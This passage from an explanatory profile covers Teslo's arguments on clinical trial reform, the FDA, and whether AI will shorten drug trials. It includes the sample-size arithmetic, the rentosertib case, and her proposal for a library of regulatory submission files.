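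There are also good reasons not to rely on Chinese trials. In 2015 China's regulator told companies to check the trial data behind more than 1,600 drug applications, most of which the companies then withdrew. Even honest data may not apply to American patients. In 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 against approving sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, without further trials. Its maker had tested it only in China, and against an older treatment than American patients would normally get.

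Security is a separate worry. CAR-T companies have to handle living cells that contain patients' DNA. In June 2025 the FDA stopped new trials that would send Americans' cells for genetic engineering to China and other countries it considered hostile. A country that depends on a rival for new medicines could also lose access to them in a conflict.

None of this counts against Teslo's main proposal, because she wants the United States to run more early trials itself. Carvykti may also be a sensible model for using foreign results. An American company invested in the drug because of the early Chinese data, and the drug then went through a later trial at American hospitals before the FDA approved it.

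### Effects on law and FDA practice

Several changes that Teslo supports have happened, but there is no good evidence that she caused any of them. The FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials on 19 December 2025, four days before she began her series. In *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research credits the SABRE project. The myeloma vote took place in April 2024, before the Washington workshop.

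In July 2025 the FDA began publishing letters in which it had refused to approve drugs. Stuart Buck had proposed something similar in one of the 2024 memos, but others had asked for it for years. The president's proposed FDA budget for 2027 included a plan to simplify early trials, which Teslo and Punjabi welcomed. Congress had not acted on the plan when they wrote in June 2026.

Her proposal on ethics committees would take longer to enact because it would change the Common Rule, a regulation on human research that 15 federal agencies adopted together in 1991. Other groups are working on trial reform too. In May 2026, Parker, Canter and colleagues published *From Research to Care*, a draft plan for modernising American trials, and asked for comments by mid-June. Their group includes Mark McClellan, a former head of the FDA.

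## Her argument about AI and drug development

In February 2026, Teslo published "AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials" with Asimov Press. She was responding to a conversation between podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Patel had pointed out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Teslo quoted Amodei as replying that trials would become much faster as AI designed better drugs, and might take one year.

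Her quotation combines remarks by two people. In the transcript that Patel published, Amodei expects trials to go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast", and Patel then supposes that they take a year. Teslo was still criticizing a view that Amodei had expressed. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well.

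### Why better drugs could mean faster trials

Amodei's essay is about AI systems that are more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, run as millions of copies, and direct experiments as well as analyse data. He expects them to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He accepts that bureaucracy slows trials, but he thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so companies need large trials to measure the benefit, and regulators then face a difficult decision.

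The statistics support him. For a simple trial that compares a drug with a placebo, researchers can estimate the number of patients they need with a rule of thumb:

patients in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised effect size, the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. A trial of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of finding one when the drug does nothing.

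If d is 0.25, each group needs 256 patients. If a better drug doubles d to 0.5, each group needs only 64. As an illustration, suppose that a company takes six months to set up a trial, recruits 20 patients a month and follows each patient for a year:

| | Effect size 0.25 | Effect size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in total | 512 | 128 |
| Setting up | 6 months | 6 months |
| Recruiting | 26 months | 6 months |
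| Following the last patient | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 44 months | 24 months |

With the better drug, the trial takes 20 months less and needs only a quarter as many patients. Doubling the effect again, to 1, shortens the trial by only about four more months, because recruitment is already short. However good the drug is, this trial can't take less than 18 months unless the company sets it up faster or regulators accept a shorter follow-up.

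### What a better drug leaves unchanged

Teslo starts from the claim that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. People have known how to build houses for centuries, she writes, but London still has a housing crisis because planning rules and local opposition limit construction. AI can help a company design a better molecule, just as it can help an architect draw a better floor plan, but the company still has to get the drug tested and approved.

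She then separates a trial's chance of success from its speed. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and most AI work in biology aims to improve that figure. But even a company with an excellent drug has to negotiate contracts with hospitals, get through ethics review, ship vials at the right temperature and wait for patients' health to change.

Teslo makes the separation too sharp, since the example above shows that a more effective drug can greatly shorten recruitment. But a smaller trial gives less information about safety. If nobody who takes a drug suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of people who took it, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. That is about 1 in 85 with 256 patients, and 1 in 21 with 64. Patients with a fatal disease might accept that uncertainty, but few healthy people would accept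 it in a preventive pill.

Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which by his count took nine months. The size of the vaccines' effect was only part of the reason the trials moved quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases, but the companies still enrolled more than 43,000 people because most volunteers would not catch the virus during the trial even without it. Institutions also changed how they behaved, which is Teslo's point. Companies saved time by overlapping the trial phases, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

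Her best evidence comes from osteoporosis. Researchers can imitate the bone loss that follows menopause by removing a rat's ovaries, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in women. By her figures, 83.7 percent of phase three osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Companies therefore need about 12 phase three trials, instead of 17, to get 10 successes. But only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, and Teslo blames the cost of trials that use fractures as the outcome.

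Another possible reason is that cheap generic drugs already work well, which leaves less room for a profitable new one. The FDA now accepts bone density as a surrogate endpoint, so the next few years should help distinguish between these explanations. If Teslo is right, cheaper trials should bring companies back.

She also considers whether AI will make drugs so reliable that trials become a formality. She answers that developers train today's systems mostly on data from cells and animals, which are poor substitutes for people. To approach certainty, developers would need much more human data, especially from small early trials in which researchers take many measurements, so AI can improve only as fast as those trials produce results.

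Amodei thinks "a few tries" in people will be enough, but how long those take depends on the rules. Suppose researchers need three rounds of small trials, one after another, and each lasts a year. If each round also takes 18 months to start, as Teslo and Punjabi say it can in the United States, the total is seven and a half years. With the six months they report for China, it is four and a half. A three-year phase three trial would then fit within Amodei's ten years in China but not in the United States.

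A reader who commented at Asimov Press argued that Teslo had the wrong kind of AI in mind, because a system more capable than the best scientists might invent much faster ways to get data, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's cells. Amodei also hopes for better laboratory models. Teslo says little in her article about this possibility, which is the best reply to her argument. But researchers would first have to check the new models against what happens in people, so the early rounds would still depend on trials, though the savings after that could be very large.

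Teslo and Amodei disagree less about policy than her article suggests. He told Patel that new drugs could jam the approval system, and that he wants the FDA to work faster. He worries less than she does about whether it will, because he thinks regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop something valuable when there is a lot of money to be made. London's housing is a good counterexample, because developers could make a great deal of money by building there but still can't get permission for enough homes. Drug companies have also had strong financial reasons for decades to shorten trials.

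Teslo expects AI to help with paperwork, choosing hospitals, finding suitable patients and handling data, but she thinks the savings will be small without reform. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, published in Elliot Hershberg's newsletter Century of Bio, takes a similar view, but also points to companies such as Formation Bio, whose founders are betting that technology can make trials much cheaper.

For early trials, she proposes copying more of Australia's system. Accredited committees with more scientific expertise would do the full review for most small-molecule drugs, and the company would only have to notify the FDA. The agency could still inspect or stop a trial, and would keep a larger role for risky treatments such as new gene therapies. People in the industry told her that Australian trials start about twice as fast. This plan is hard to reconcile with her proposal to let researchers choose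 their committee, because they could choose a lenient one, and no other body would examine the science before the trial began.

### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a useful test of both arguments. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. According to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, the company used one AI system to identify the protein to target and another to design the molecule.

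In a 12-week phase two trial, researchers measured how much air patients could force out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams of the drug once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on a placebo. Insilico then decided to skip a larger phase two trial and go straight to phase three in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. That supports Amodei's view that companies can move faster when a drug looks good.

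The phase three trial itself is conventional. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company has taken 9 to 18 months to get from nothing to a drug candidate. After that, he said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The company plans to give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks.

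The formula suggests that the company could have enrolled far fewer patients. The two groups in the earlier trial differed by about 119 millilitres. If the standard deviation were 200 millilitres, an illustrative figure, d would be about 0.6 and the company would need roughly 90 patients in total. With 320, it could detect an effect about half as large. The larger trial is a sensible precaution, because promising results from small trials often shrink in larger ones. Treating more people for a year also gives better evidence on safety.

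Insilico announced that it had dosed the first patient on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if all went well. Each patient's treatment takes only one of those years. Recruitment, analysis and regulatory review take up most of the rest, and Teslo wants to shorten that part.

Amodei could fairly reply that Insilico did not have the kind of AI he describes, and that nobody yet knows whether rentosertib works well enough to be one of the highly effective drugs he has in mind. AI's ability to produce such drugs is also unproven. By mid-2026, according to ProMarket, regulators had not approved any drug discovered with AI, and in 2025 the AI drug company Recursion had dropped its leading candidate after early signs of benefit failed to last. Rentosertib therefore supports Teslo's argument about today's trials, but it can't show what would happen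 with much better drugs.

### The files that companies send to the FDA

Teslo also proposes making AI more useful by giving developers better documents to train it on. She set out this proposal in "Biotech's Lost Archive", which the Institute for Progress published on 11 August 2025 in a collection of projects it wanted people to build.

The documents are the ones companies send to regulators in a standard format called the Common Technical Document. EUPATI's *Common Technical Document*, a glossary entry for patients, lists five parts:

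- administrative and prescribing information, which varies by country
- summaries of the other parts
- details of how the company makes the drug and checks its quality
- laboratory and animal studies
- reports of trials in people

A file can run to 20,000 pages. It starts when a company asks to begin testing in people and grows as the company adds results. It also includes most of the company's correspondence with the FDA, so a reader could see which plans the agency questioned and how the company answered.

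Founders of small companies told Teslo that they would most like to see the manufacturing details. Manufacturing work takes 13 to 17 percent of research and development spending, and small companies often have to hire expensive consultants to do it, while large companies can consult their own old files. Teslo cites a study of 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, in which familiarity with the process explained 30 to 55 percent of large companies' advantage in approval times.

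AI could increase that advantage. Novo Nordisk trained a system on its own trial reports, and one of its managers said the system had cut the time to write a report from 12 weeks to 10 minutes. Teslo thinks a small company with enough files could use a similar system to draft its application, find out how others had tested a similar product, and predict the FDA's objections.

These savings are useful, but 12 weeks is only about 3 percent of an eight-year programme. In 2025 Teslo wrote that "AI stands ready to revolutionize drug development", but in 2026 she expected it to help only at the margins. The two positions are compatible if the larger gains depend on opening the files, which is an institutional reform. But even with perfect paperwork, a company would still have to recruit and follow its patients.

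### Why the files are secret

Teslo stresses that the FDA cannot simply publish the files. Federal law protects trade secrets because Congress worried that companies would otherwise be reluctant to hand over their data. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential business information.

Courts used to decide whether a company's document was confidential by asking whether its release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected that test and ruled that information can count as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and shares it on the understanding that it will stay secret. The main text of Teslo's paper still describes the older test, although her appendix explains the change. She also describes researchers who asked for the file on an HIV drug that Roche had abandoned.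 The FDA released 464 pages but nothing about manufacturing, more than 20 years after the file had been active.

Her solution is to buy files from bankrupt companies. American bankruptcy courts can approve the sale of a failed company's data along with its other property, so the FDA would not have to release anything. In one case a buyer paid $25,000 each for two complete files. Teslo proposes a fund that would buy 100 files, 20 for each of five types of drug, for about $2.5 million. Its staff would remove patients' personal details and put the files in a searchable public library.

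The price is attractive, but it comes from a single bankruptcy and leaves out the cost of lawyers, engineers and running the library. Sellers might also ask for more once they knew a fund was looking for files. The collection would be good for looking up how other companies had handled a problem, but less useful for training a system to predict approvals, because 100 files is a small sample and bankrupt companies are likely to have few successful applications. Many such companies simply ran out of money, so their files wouldn't always show what the FDA would have decided.

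In her January 2026 interview with Complex Systems, Teslo described a different route, which she called the Common Technical Document Project. Companies would volunteer the parts of their files that they did not consider trade secrets, and could learn from what others shared. She was particularly interested in how companies designed trials, recruited patients and dealt with side effects.

| | Buying from bankrupt companies | Asking companies to share |
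|---|---|---|
| Which files | Mostly failed or unfinished programmes | Could include approved drugs |
| Manufacturing details | Included if the seller owns them | Companies would probably hold many back |
| Main cost | Buying and preparing the files | Companies' time and legal checks |
| Main obstacle | Other bidders and creditors | Little reason to go first |

The two routes would complement each other. McKenzie gave a good example of information that companies could share safely. If a textbook lists six equivalent ways to do a laboratory step and the FDA readily accepts two of them, knowing which two could save a company months, and no business depends on keeping that secret.

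Teslo went further and said that companies developing drugs for the same disease aren't really competing, because patients can benefit from more than one. This is hard to accept, since they compete for sales and often for trial patients, and her own paper quotes the Novo Nordisk manager's estimate that a day's head start can be worth $15 million. A company could reasonably refuse to help a rival catch up, even if its file contained no valuable formula.

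Giving companies access to the library only if they share files would shut out new companies, which have none to share and are the ones Teslo most wants to help. But opening the library to everyone would let companies use it without contributing. A philanthropic fund could avoid both problems for a while by paying for the first contributions.

Teslo says that anyone who wants to revive a failed drug could outbid the fund for its files, so the purchase wouldn't stop a promising treatment. But if the fund bought them and published the manufacturing details, a later buyer couldn't keep those details secret and might be less willing to invest. Creditors could object for the same reason. The fund could reduce this risk by waiting several years before publishing, though the information would then be less up to date.

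Neither route appears to have produced a public library so far. In January 2026, Teslo said companies had responded well but she still needed a few to commit. She described the project as early-stage, with a website to follow. Since then, neither she nor the Institute for Progress appears to have announced collecting or publishing any files.

Meanwhile, the FDA began opening a small part of its records in 2025 by publishing rejection letters. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, reports that the agency has also promised to release new letters as it issues them. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* describes one in which the FDA doubted the safety data for MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Other companies can learn about such mistakes from the letters, but the letters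 don't include the thousands of pages the FDA was judging.

### AI risk and regulation

Teslo's main articles on AI are about medicine. She does not appear to have published a view on catastrophic risks from AI, how governments should regulate it, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Her old description of her newsletter as "anti-safetyist" is not evidence of her views on AI safety. The closest she has come to a warning about AI was in August 2025, when she wrote that it could widen the gap between large and small drug companies if only the large ones had enough files to train it.
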